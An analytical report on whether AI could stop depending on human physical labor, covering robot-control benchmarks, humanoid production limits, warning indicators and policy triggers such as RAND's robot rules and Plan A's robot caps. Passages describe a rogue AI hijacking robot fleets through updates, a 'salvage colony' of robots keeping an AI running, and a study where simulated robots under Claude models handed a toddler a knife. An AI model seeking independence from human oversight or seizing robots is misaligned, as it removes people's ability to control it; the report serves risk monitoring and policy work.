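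The models mostly failed when they controlled robots directly. Each model made 200 attempts at simulated kitchen tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a plate on a stove, and the success rates ranged from 0 to 5.5 percent. No model got a fallen humanoid to stand up, even though the researchers paused the simulation while the model decided what to do. Balancing a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second, but the models could issue only one every few seconds.

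Small changes in how a model connected to the robot greatly affected its performance. When the best model could point a cursor at an object and read its distance, its success rate on ten of the kitchen tasks rose from 6 to 32 percent. Models also did far better when they supervised a trained arm controller. On familiar tasks, the controller did better without supervision. But on three new tasks that the controller could never complete alone, it succeeded in a significant share of attempts when the strongest model supervised it.

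The models did worse with the real robot. None of them could walk it once around an office, mainly because they lost track of its position. In one run, the robot caught its leg in a trash can and dragged the can for a couple of meters.

Results from November are much stronger. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 64.9 percent of attempts on RoboDojo Sim, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, according to DoNews' *“话痨”Fable 5.2* (2026). The previous version, Fable 5.1, succeeded in 27.6 percent. A single model release more than doubled the score without any change to the simulated body, which is the kind of jump the overhang argument predicts.

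Models can also get around their slow reactions by writing a robot's program in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports that programs developed with Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 221 of 240 trials on a real two-armed robot. The model took no part once the trials began. The trials covered only eight tasks, so they don't show how well such programs would work on a job nobody had planned for.

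Specialized robot models are improving quickly too. In July, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 could control a humanoid's whole body, but its dexterity lagged, according to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). Just over three months later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor with better dexterity and reliability. It succeeded at picking up pastries with tongs 100 percent of the time, up from 5 percent for an earlier model, and at closing a toolbox 93 percent of the time, up from zero, according to *刚被判“死刑”的具身模型，被谷歌救了？* (Huxiu, 2026).

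The new Google model also ran a humanoid that sorted parts on Mercedes production lines with a 96 percent success rate. Google didn't disclose how long the robot ran or how often people took over, so the trial is better evidence of skill than of steady work. Cotra had said she would expect self-sufficient AI to take longer if Google's robot software stagnated for a couple of years, but the software hasn't stagnated.

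Owners may still hesitate to install a more capable model. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models by having them control a simulated robot. The models nearly always gave safe answers to written questions about the same situations, but they often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. One brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real rates should be lower. Still, a company would want to test for such mistakes before updating thousands of machines.

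### Could one update reach every robot?

Robot companies are building ways to distribute better software quickly. In October, Physical Intelligence opened a service that runs its AI models in the cloud and controls other makers' robots over a network (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The company can replace the underlying model without modifying the robots. But customers normally adapt the model to their tasks with their own data, so an update wouldn't improve every robot equally or on the same day.

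Skills don't always transfer even between robots of the same type. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a model that inserted a pipe correctly 93 percent of the time on one robot arm succeeded in only one of ten trials on another arm of that type. Newer models may transfer skills better. Physical Intelligence's latest model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller ones, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). If results like this become routine, updates could spread much faster across fleets of different robots.

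The same update channels create a security risk. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a RAND paper, warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. A hostile government or a rogue AI might exploit a flaw common to many robots and then direct them to block roads or attack fuel tanks. The paper adds that too few trained people might be left to repair the damage if robots had already taken over much of the repair work.

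RAND's count includes drones and self-driving cars, which can do great damage but can't rebuild a pump or wire a transformer. An update could therefore make existing robots dangerous long before they could replace the people in the AI production stack.

### Hands, touch and unwritten knowledge

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that robots lack, and that robots don't have the sensors to collect the right training data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands described in Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* have 17 and 94 sensors. According to the same article, an average man can lift 20 kilograms or more with each hand, but an advanced five-fingered robot hand could lift only 4.

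If Brooks is right, the overhang is small for delicate work, because no software update can add a sensor. Inference Magazine argues that AI wouldn't speed up hardware research as much as software research, since someone still has to build a new hand and see whether it survives a month of heavy use. Lee raised the possibility that the hand is like a bird's wing. Engineers have built airplanes that outperform birds in many ways, but nothing that matches a bird's efficiency and can also land on a branch.

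A reader's comment below the Inference Magazine article argues the opposite view, that because people learn to steer an unfamiliar robot within hours, an AI smarter than people should manage at least as well with the same hardware. People with hook-shaped artificial hands, which have almost no sense of touch, also farm and weld. These examples show that many jobs don't need a human-like hand, but they are less convincing for work done by feel where no camera can see, such as reaching a connector at the back of a cabinet. Much of the maintenance in chip plants and power stations is done this way.

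Software also can't instantly supply knowledge that nobody has written down. Suppose an AI needs to see a fault 20 times to learn how to fix it. If the fault occurs once a year on each of 100 machines, the AI would need about ten weeks. If it occurs once a decade on each machine, the AI would need two years. Once one AI had learned the repair, though, it could share that knowledge with every other plant at once. Lee conceded that by the time AI has automated the routine work, some system may already have the knowledge the others need. Recording repairs now would therefore make a later change more sudden.

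Wear would also limit a sudden change. Most humanoids have been used in laboratories and shows, not on long shifts. If better software put them to work for 4,000 hours a year, faults like Lee's worn-out elbow motor would appear across the whole fleet within months, and people would have to repair them.

### How much work is waiting in existing robots?

The teleoperation gap and the number of robots together give a rough size for the overhang:

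Overhang = *N* × *H* × (*v*ₜ − *v*ₐ)

Here *N* is the number of working robots, *H* is the hours each could work in a year, *v*ₜ is a robot's speed under human control as a fraction of a person's, and *v*ₐ is its speed when it works on its own, measured the same way. At most about 54,000 humanoids are in use. If each worked 4,000 hours a year and had the same gap between the two speeds as PhAIL's arm, the overhang would be 43 million hours. That is the work of about 22,000 people, or roughly 0.1 percent of a 20-million-person workforce.

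The overhang could be much larger among the 5 million industrial robots in factories. If better software let one in ten of them do an extra full-time job, those robots would replace 500,000 people. But these arms are bolted in place, and many would first need cameras, new grippers or a different controller, which somebody would have to install at each site.

Some critics imagine a salvage colony in which a few robots keep one AI running on abandoned equipment. The shortage of robots is a weaker objection to this scenario because it needs only a few. If the robots' hands were good enough, a software advance might supply much of what such a colony would otherwise lack.

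### How fast could new robots follow?

If software suddenly made humanoids useful, demand would far exceed supply. Denain and Rivière looked at how quickly factories responded to earlier shocks. American fighter-plane production was growing 25 percent a year before the country mobilized for the Second World War, then nearly tripled each year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. If a shock of that size hit at the end of 2027, when they assume makers will be building 200,000 humanoids a year, output would reach 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

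Shortages of parts and factories would probably keep production below that. The table shows how many humanoids a year the world's current output of each part could support if robot makers bought all of it.

| Part | Humanoids per year |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers (gears for large joints) | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers (gears often used in elbows) | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (compact gears for wrists and fingers) | 1 million |
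| Torque sensors | 1.25 million |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million |

These limits assume fairly simple hands. Better hands would make each robot more useful, but they could also require more reducers. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators per hand, and Denain and Rivière think designs like this could triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many of every type, the ceiling would fall to about 170,000 robots a year.

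Reducer makers could expand, because making the gears doesn't require a clean room or the precision of a chip plant. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock, and think a shock could increase it 10 to 30 times. New robot factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China. They usually take longer in the West, but companies there could convert car plants in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

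After allowing for these limits, Denain and Rivière judge that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. If production grew steadily to those rates, about 2 to 3 million humanoids would be in service by then in the first case and 4.5 to 7.5 million in the second. Denain and Rivière expect makers to spend much of 2028 building factories, which would lower these totals. A robot working at half human speed for 4,000 hours a year would replace about one full-time worker.

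Even the higher total falls short of the tens of millions of people who may now work in the AI production stack. It could be enough if the robots worked faster, if specialized machines did much of the work, or if an AI needed to sustain a smaller population. The estimates also assume that ordinary managers and workers run the factories. AI direction and robots that help build other robots could speed up production in the later years, but the first new plants would still take months to build.

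### What could change suddenly?

The times below are rough judgments, counted from the release of software that could steer a robot as well as a skilled person.

| Change | Likely time |
|---|---|
| Connected robots get better at the work they already do | Days to weeks |
| Other robots get new training, cameras or grippers | Months |
| The first new robot factories open | Six to nine months at best |
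| AI learns rare repairs at chip plants | Months to years |
| Makers build millions of humanoids a year | About three years |
| Robots get hands with a human-like sense of touch | Unknown, probably years |

Cotra sees another route that could be faster and would not show up in robot counts. Very intelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves. She finds this hard to rule out. Lee thinks such machines could take decades to develop.

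For the robot route, two measures would show how much could change at once. The first is the number of installed robots that accept remote updates. The count should include only working robots that don't need new hardware to run better software, and it should separate them by type, since a vacuum cleaner and a two-armed robot could take on very different work. Nobody appears to publish such a count, although makers that update their own robots must have most of the data.

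The second is the teleoperation gap on real tasks from the AI production stack, such as replacing a server cable or a pump seal. Testers would need skilled operators, the best available controls and the same robot throughout. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a possible starting point, a test that lets each AI model practice ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, then scores the model in rooms it hasn't seen. Testing human operators in the same simulated rooms would measure the gap in skill, though only physical tests would reveal problems with touch and wear.

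The gap between robots' human-steered and autonomous results can mislead on its own, because it shrinks when software improves and grows when robot hands improve. A small gap could mean that robots already do the job well or that their bodies can't do it even when a person steers them. Testers should therefore publish the two results separately, along with the time a person takes to do the job by hand.

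## How could the measures be combined into a warning?

If two reliable signs appear for separate reasons, they can raise the estimated probability that AI's dependence on human physical labor is ending from 5 percent to 77 percent. The second sign adds little if both appear for the same reason. Many of the signs visible in 2026, such as rising robot shipments, new factories and falling prices, could all result from a boom in robot investment. Nobody appears to run a warning system for the end of this dependence. The closest model is a Stanford tracker of American economic data, which would probably show the change late.

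### The measures side by side

In the table, a measure leads or lags relative to the end of human labor in the AI production stack.

| Measure | What it detects | Leads or lags | Publication | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid shipments | Supply of robot bodies | Leads | Quarterly or half-yearly | Count toys or wheeled models |
| Paid robot work | Useful, steady output | Leads | Irregular company reports | Report only the best week |
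| Operator share | Human help at a distance | Leads | No regular series | Leave out standby time |
| Cost per human-equivalent hour | Motive to replace workers | Leads | No regular series | Leave out repairs and operators |
| Driverless miles | Automation of transport | Leads | Quarterly in California | Drive empty cars |
| Teleoperation gap | Room for sudden improvement | Leads | Occasional studies | Choose easy tasks |
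| Direct labor | Hours per unit in one industry | Lags | Yearly | Outsource the work |
| Longest unattended run | Sites that can work without people | Leads slightly | No regular series | Stock up and do repairs beforehand |
| Network-adjusted capital share | Workers' share of payments along a supply chain | Lags | Tracker updated monthly; detailed tables every five years | Hard to game, but prices distort it |
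| Closure | Inputs that robots make without people | Leads slightly | No regular series | Count kinds of part instead of cost |

The most informative measures mostly lack regular data series, so a warning system built today would have to rely heavily on shipments, which an investment boom can inflate, and on direct labor, which changes late.

Companies could also make their operations look more dependent on human labor than they are. A chip company that expected new rules once its plants could run without workers might keep a few idle technicians on site. A robot maker looking for investors has the opposite incentive, because it wants its machines to seem independent.

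### Stanford's grading rule

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its Takeoff Tracker in June and soon renamed it the Transformation Tracker. It grades 12 series of American data, including productivity growth, interest rates and electricity generation, for signs of explosive growth driven by AI.

For each series, the lab fits a straight-line trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It also estimates how far and for how long the series tends to stray from its trend. It then simulates many possible paths after 2019, assuming the trend stopped in 2010 and the series only fluctuated around its 2010 level. The grade depends on where the past year's actual average falls among the simulated averages.

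| Position among the simulations | Grade |
|---|---|
| 95th percentile or higher | Strong evidence |
| 80th percentile up to the 95th | Mild evidence |
| Between the 20th and 80th | Neutral |
| 20th percentile or lower | Contradictory evidence |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) listed three mild grades as of May. In July the tracker showed two strong grades, four mild and six neutral, and the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation. The fourth mild grade came from real interest rates, which can rise for many reasons unrelated to AI.

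If nothing unusual were happening, each of the 12 series would have a 20 percent chance of a mild or strong grade, so about two would get one. Six did, but three of those measure investment in computing equipment, software or research, so they tend to rise together.

Stopping the trend in 2010 also makes high grades easier to reach. Suppose a share has risen by half a percentage point a year, both before and after 2020. It would now be 8 points above its 2010 level and could easily earn a strong grade, although its rate of increase hadn't changed. The lab chose this method because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. Both strong grades, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, went to series that are continuing long upward trends. A warning system should also test for a break from the trend, since the continuation of an old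 trend isn't evidence that something new has begun.

The percentile cut-offs could still be useful for measures of physical labor. For example, the 2025 productivity gain in American electric power was 1.5 standard deviations above the earlier average. If yearly changes follow a bell curve, that is about the 93rd percentile, or mild evidence. Averaging 2025 with the loss in 2024 lowers the result to about the 76th percentile, which is neutral. Using two-year averages would have avoided a false alarm, but would also delay the response to a real change.

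Humanoid shipments can't be graded this way because there were almost none before 2020.

### What economic results miss early on

When the lab launched the tracker, lab director Erik Brynjolfsson warned against relying on anecdotes or lagging indicators (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). But the tracker deliberately leaves out leading indicators, which the lab considers more speculative, and follows economic results instead. Those results might not show the start of the change.

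One problem with using capital's share of national income as a warning is that it barely responds to changes in small industries. If machines took over every job in an industry that pays 0.2 percent of American wages, capital's share would rise by only about 0.1 percentage points. That rise would be lost in ordinary fluctuations, even if AI couldn't do without the industry.

Averaging causes a further delay. If growth jumped from 2 to 6 percent and stayed there, a one-year average would show only 4 percent after six months.

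Early spending on a new technology can also hide its benefits. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that companies must first invest in new processes and skills, an investment that national accounts measure poorly. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth in the early years and overstate it later. A chip company might spend years redesigning its machines for robots before its measured output per hour improved.

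The opposite mistake is to credit AI with an improvement that has another cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI's effect on overall productivity growth has been small so far. They think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

The lab's other two dashboards give earlier information. One uses payroll records to compare jobs by their exposure to AI. Since late 2022, employment has grown 2 percent a year in the least exposed fifth of occupations and 1.1 percent in the most exposed fifth. This measure of exposure mostly reflects what language models can do, so the least exposed group probably includes many manual jobs. A sudden fall in that group's employment would be worth investigating. The other dashboard includes a survey of companies in four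 countries, which found relatively large gaps between current and expected use of robotics and self-driving vehicles. Companies' plans are a leading indicator, but they can easily be dropped.

### Updating on one signal, then two

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the physical-labor bottleneck will end soon, say within five years. A signal fires 80 percent of the time when the end is near and 10 percent of the time when it isn't.

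In 1,000 such situations, the change would be near in 50, and the signal would fire in 40 of those. It would also fire in 95 of the other 950. Of the 135 alarms, 40 would be correct, so an alarm raises the probability that the change is near from 5 percent to about 30 percent.

A second signal of the same quality, if independent of the first, would fire in 32 of the 40 real cases and about 9.5 of the 95 false ones. When both signals fire, the probability that the case is real is 32 / 41.5, or about 77 percent.

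The same result follows from odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds start at 1 to 19. Each signal that fires multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.1, or 8, so two signals bring them to 64 to 19. A signal that doesn't fire multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.9, so if one signal fires and the other doesn't, the probability is only about 9 percent.

Now suppose the two signals are humanoid shipments and announcements of new robot factories, and an investment boom can trigger both. When the change isn't near, there is a 10 percent chance of a boom. Each signal appears 82 percent of the time during a boom and 2 percent of the time without one. Each still has a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, but both now give false alarms together in 6.8 percent of cases, instead of the 1 percent expected if they were independent. If the signals are still independent when the change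 is near, seeing both raises the probability that it is near to about 33 percent, compared with 30 percent from one signal alone.

Humanoid robot companies raised about $3 billion in 2025, up from $1.4 billion in 2024, according to State of AI, an investor-run publication. That money can pay for factories, discounts and free trials before the robots are useful. State of AI now looks for evidence that is harder to buy, such as whether customers renew their contracts, how much they use the robots and how often people have to intervene. If shipments surged, a fall in operator share would strengthen the warning much more than a second count of shipments would.

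The 80 and 10 percent rates are assumptions. The change has never happened, so nobody can count how often a signal preceded it. False-alarm rates are easier to estimate, using past waves of automation. If each signal's false-alarm rate were 20 percent instead of 10, two independent signals would raise the probability to 46 percent instead of 77.

### Humanoids or machines of any kind?

In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagreed about which measure deserves the most attention. Lee called humanoids "a canary in the coal mine." He expects specialized machines to leave odd jobs for people. If robotics advanced quickly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong about the timing, even if the robots weren't very good.

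Cotra would track how much machines of any kind have taken over the work in the AI production stack. If automation isn't spreading through the stack by any route, she would conclude that progress is slower than she expects.

| What happens | Lee's measure | Cotra's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids multiply and the stack becomes more automated | Sooner | Sooner |
| Humanoids multiply but the stack hardly changes | Sooner | Later |
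| Specialized machines spread and humanoids stay rare | People still essential | Sooner |
| Neither changes much | Later | Later |

The second row is closest to the evidence from 2026. Humanoid production is growing fast, while direct labor has risen since 2019 in four of the six American industries compared earlier. But shipments alone don't meet Lee's test, because his argument is about humanoids that companies can put into a growing share of jobs, and few of the new ones do such work.

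Each measure has a weakness that the other helps to correct. The number of humanoids can surge without replacing any workers, and the automated share of the stack can reach 99 percent while every site still needs a human worker. Cotra and Lee would both care about how many hours humanoids work inside chip plants, power stations and mines. Both also want to track the robots' capabilities. Cotra wants one graph of how good robot hands are and another of how many humanoids factories make, and Lee adds cost and ease of repair.

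### What forecasters expect

Denain and Rivière released their study of robot production with a series of questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which lists ten. The table gives most of the forecasts, as of early December unless noted.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| When will commercial robots be able to build a personal computer on their own? | August 2030 (as of June) | 19 |
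| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| What share of precision reducers will Chinese companies ship by the end of 2030? | 67% | 11 |
| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.5 | 15 |
| What is the most drone deliveries in any year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| How many criteria for wide use in American homes will robots meet before 2033? | 3.8 | 18 |
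| Will a military deploy 5,000 four-legged robots in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will Russia or Ukraine deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in one year before 2031? | 25% | 53 |

The computer and house questions are the most relevant to AI's dependence on labor. Building a computer involves small parts and loose cables, which robots still struggle with, and expanding AI requires a lot of construction. Both forecasts are closer to Cotra's expectations than to Lee's. But they are forecasts of the first robots that can do a job, and Lee expects a long delay between a capable prototype and mass production.

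The $500 billion forecast is a reason to be cautious about using shipments, factory capacity and company valuations as signals. A project of that size, about 170 times the 2025 investment in humanoid companies, could raise all three together, whether or not the robots could replace people.

Forecasts can change as soon as news arrives, which makes them faster than any official statistic. Between June and December, Metaculus forecasters raised the chance that four-legged robots would be deployed from 40 to 50 percent. The ground-vehicle forecast fell from 30 percent in August to 25 percent, and the $500 billion forecast on Metaculus moved by 9 percentage points in a week. Many of the forecasting groups are so small that a few people can shift the result. Forecasters also read the same shipment counts and company announcements as everyone else, so their forecasts are better used as a summary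 of those signals than as an independent signal.

A separate question drew more forecasters but is less closely tied to useful work. In July, 112 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74 percent chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030. None of the questions in the table covers labor in chip plants or power grids. A better question for this purpose would be when a modern chip plant will first run for 30 days with nobody inside and recover from its own faults.

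### Is there time to respond?

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose software that makes humanoids broadly useful appears in January of year one, and three years later manufacturers are making millions of them a year, close to Denain and Rivière's estimate. Suppose also that a government needs two years to pass and enforce a new law.

| Signal | When it appears | Time left | Enough for a two-year response? |
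|---|---|---|---|
| Test of robot skill | March of year one | 34 months | Yes |
| Shipments from the first new factories | March of year two | 22 months | No |
| Yearly direct-labor figures for year two | June of year three | 7 months | No |

If officials waited for several years of falling direct labor, they would confirm the change only after it had happened. Even the skill test would leave them too little time to respond if they spent a year waiting for a second signal.

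The length of the warning also depends on the kind of machines needed. Denain and Rivière note that the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing during the Second World War, despite urgent demand and huge government spending. But production of small attack drones for the war in Ukraine began in workshops rather than traditional factories and grew to more than 2 million a year. If simple specialized machines were enough for much of the stack, the warning could be shorter than one based on humanoid factories.

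Acting on the first signal saves time but causes more false alarms. The table uses the same two independent signals as the earlier example.

| When to sound the alarm | Real changes caught | False alarms when no change is near | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| When one chosen signal fires | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| When either signal fires | 96% | 19% | 21% |
| Only when both fire | 64% | 1% | 77% |

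Whether to act on one signal or wait for both depends on how much the response costs and how much harm it would prevent. If a response costs *C* and would prevent harm worth *B* when the change is near, it is worth taking if the probability that the change is near exceeds *C* / *B*. A response that costs $1 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm is worthwhile above 10 percent, so one signal is enough. If it costs $5 billion, the threshold is 50 percent, and both signals are needed.

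Cotra and Lee's disagreement over delays also affects this choice. If companies in the AI industry deploy robots within a couple of years of the robots becoming capable, as Cotra expects, a response that takes two years has to begin almost as soon as robots pass the skill tests. If deployment takes decades, as Lee expects, governments can wait for better evidence. Repeated false alarms are then the greater danger, because officials may start to ignore later warnings.

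## What policies could be tied to the measures?

Governments could make companies report how much work their robots do, set security and shutdown rules, keep robots away from certain sites, or limit robot production. No country appears to have tied any of these to a measured level of automation. The best-known proposal for a production limit would let robot production quadruple every year, about as fast as production of humanoid robots has grown recently.

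### The parts of a trigger

A policy trigger is a threshold that officials choose in advance, together with an action that follows when a measure crosses it. For example, American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous close, a rule that applies during most of the trading day. The index is the measure, a 7 percent fall is the threshold, and the halt is the action. The exchanges certify that the threshold has been crossed.

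A robot trigger needs the same five parts, but certification is harder because the hours that robots work, unlike a public share index, appear only in the records of companies that may want to avoid the trigger's consequences. The certifier would therefore need the power to inspect sites.

In AI safety, such triggers are usually called if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky described them in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help from it. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 worked this way, and 16 companies made similar pledges at a 2024 summit in Seoul. These commitments were voluntary, and the companies largely acted as their own certifiers.

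Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, has suggested using triggers to settle arguments about slowing AI down. People who expect rapid change and people who doubt it would agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent. If enough of them appeared within a set time, both sides would become more open to a slowdown. The doubters could accept this because they don't expect the signs to appear. TheZvi, who quotes the proposal in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, likes it in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honor it, since people have ignored many earlier red lines.

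The proposal suits Cotra and Lee's disagreement well. Lee expects people to remain essential to the AI production stack for decades, so he should have little reason to object to a rule that took effect only when they stopped being essential. Unemployment would be a poor measure of when to apply the rule, because machines could take over the stack while most people still had jobs elsewhere.

### Actions from light to heavy

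| Action | Measure that could trigger it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of robot output, hours and operator share | None; the other triggers need the data | Partial, mainly for self-driving cars |
| Security and shutdown rules | Number of robots that accept remote updates | European Union rules due to apply in January 2027 |
| Limits on capabilities or sites | Operator share; longest unattended run | No-fly zones for drones; little for other robots |
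| Caps on production | Net hours of robot work; closure | None known |

The European Union has done the most on security and shutdown. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of most connected products, including many robots, to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. Its new Machinery Regulation calls for a way to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely. Both laws apply regardless of how many robots there are or how much they do.

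In the United States, federal regulators collect crash reports on self-driving cars, and California collects robotaxi data. Factories have no similar duty to report what their robots do. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether robot imports threaten national security. The investigation could lead to tariffs, which would raise the price of foreign robots regardless of how independently they work. SCSP's *Memorandum for President Trump on a National Robotics Strategy* calls for faster adoption, partly to relieve labor shortages.

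China's government is also promoting robots. MERICS, a German research institute, attributes the country's robot expansion partly to a growing labor shortage and ambitious state policies. Provinces are investing in companies whose AI learns from workers on factory floors, according to Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi's *Embodied AI* (2025). That could help AI acquire unwritten knowledge, the lack of which Lee considers a major obstacle. A government committee is writing safety and other standards for humanoid robots, but these don't limit how many robots companies can make.

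Reporting has to come first because no other trigger can work without data. *We don't even measure national robotic labor capacity* argues that the United States lacks this data. It estimates that a humanoid draws about 1.1 kilowatts, so 10 million of them would need about 11 gigawatts. Electricity records could therefore help inspectors find a very large unreported fleet, but not a small one.

### RAND's options

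A RAND paper by Vermeer and colleagues warns about hijacked robots and groups protections into three layers. Manufacturers would first design robots to fail safely, then secure them against tampering and hacking. Laws would form the top layer, ranging from manufacturer liability to bans. The paper gives nine example rules for mobile robots.

| Rule | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) in robot controllers | Allow only narrower AI to steer the robot |
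| Ban AGI from building or downloading controllers | Require a person to authorize and supervise this |
| Ban most wireless reception | Let only authorized sources contact a working robot |
| Limit speed, reach and force | Reduce the harm a robot can do, for example in elder care |
| Require wired updates | Change software only while the robot is at an authorized charging station |
| Require secure human access | Let authorized people redirect a robot that malfunctions |
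| Require keep-away receivers | Make robots respond to signals around places such as refineries |
| Require safe shutdown | Make a failing robot avoid people first, then critical infrastructure |
| Require a status beacon | Announce the robot's location and condition to those nearby |

Several of these rules would slow a sudden change in what robots can do. If updates had to be wired, a company couldn't change a whole fleet while the robots were working. The wireless ban could also stop services like Physical Intelligence's, which controls other makers' robots from the cloud, unless regulators authorized those services.

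RAND also considers bans for particular places and uses. One would keep even vacuuming robots out of military command centers and the Oval Office, where the risk of spying outweighs the labor they save. Another would stop civilians from owning armed, generally capable robots. A third would prohibit fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials. The third comes closest to limiting closure, because it would keep people in a production chain even when machines could run it alone.

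Vermeer and colleagues conclude that governments could adopt few, if any, broad restrictions without economic cost. Mobility, skilled hands and onboard computing make a robot more useful, but also more dangerous if someone hijacks it. They therefore prefer rules that vary by setting, and robots that have only the abilities their jobs require.

Lee expects specialized robots to leave odd jobs for people, so a preference for them could also prolong the physical-labor bottleneck. But RAND's main concern is hijacking, so a fleet could obey all nine rules, apart from the limits on AGI, and still replace many of the people in a chip plant.

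### Robot limits in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, is a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends this scenario rather than predicting it, and gives something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance.

In the scenario that *Plan A by AI 2040* reviews on the forum LessWrong, the participating countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor data centers. They also let robot and computing production grow no more than fourfold a year. According to figures quoted in the review, the United States caps robots at 80 million in 2032, and demand from companies is so high that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

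Selling 80 million permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 per American. The governments in the scenario give the money to their citizens.

A permit would also raise the cost of robot work. If it never expired and its owner could transfer it to a new robot, 10 percent interest on its price would come to $20,000 a year. For the $30,000 robot in the cost example, that would add $10 to each human-equivalent hour, bringing the total to $24.70. Companies would use robots where doing so saved the most money and keep people in other jobs.

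In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that the growth limits aren't one of the plan's core principles. Governments in the scenario limit growth to about one doubling a year because they fear that very fast growth would be destabilizing. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gives another reason for the limits in *Introducing Plan A*. If the American economy grew 150 percent a year and China's grew 100 percent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years and could crush its rival.

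The limits would also make the agreement easier to undo. If it collapsed, each side would destroy the computing capacity that the other had built under it. Large robot workforces could quickly rebuild the chip plants, so a cap on robots would help prevent each side from replacing that capacity. The LessWrong reviewer wonders whether the cap is redundant, since the scenario also provides for destroying the robots, but doubts that destroying them would work reliably.

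The same reviewer largely endorses Plan A but expects the robot cap to be its hardest part to negotiate. The two countries would have to define "robot" and divide the total. Dividing it by population would give China about four times the American share, but China has recently been installing ten times as many industrial robots as the United States. The United States would object to dividing it by existing robots. The reviewer suggests leaving the cap out of the main agreement for a year or two, but also worries that 2032 is too late, having predicted a large shock to jobs by 2031.

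Other critics doubt that governments could run such a system. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that China is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure, and the United States to directing companies quickly. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan lacks a procedure for settling disputes before one side destroys the other's data centers. A policy triggered by a robot count would need such a procedure too, because a dispute over the count could otherwise become a crisis.

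### OpenAI's proposed measure for AI models

A recent proposal for limiting AI models shows how a measure can miss part of what it is meant to track. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that in November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

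OpenAI published its own measurements, although this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (TheZvi, 2026) called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how smart AI gets and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposed limits would act as a series of triggers, and perplexity is the suggested measure.

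Pachocki's measure applies to base models, which have been trained only to predict text. Later training, such as reinforcement learning, can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push companies to rely more on later training.

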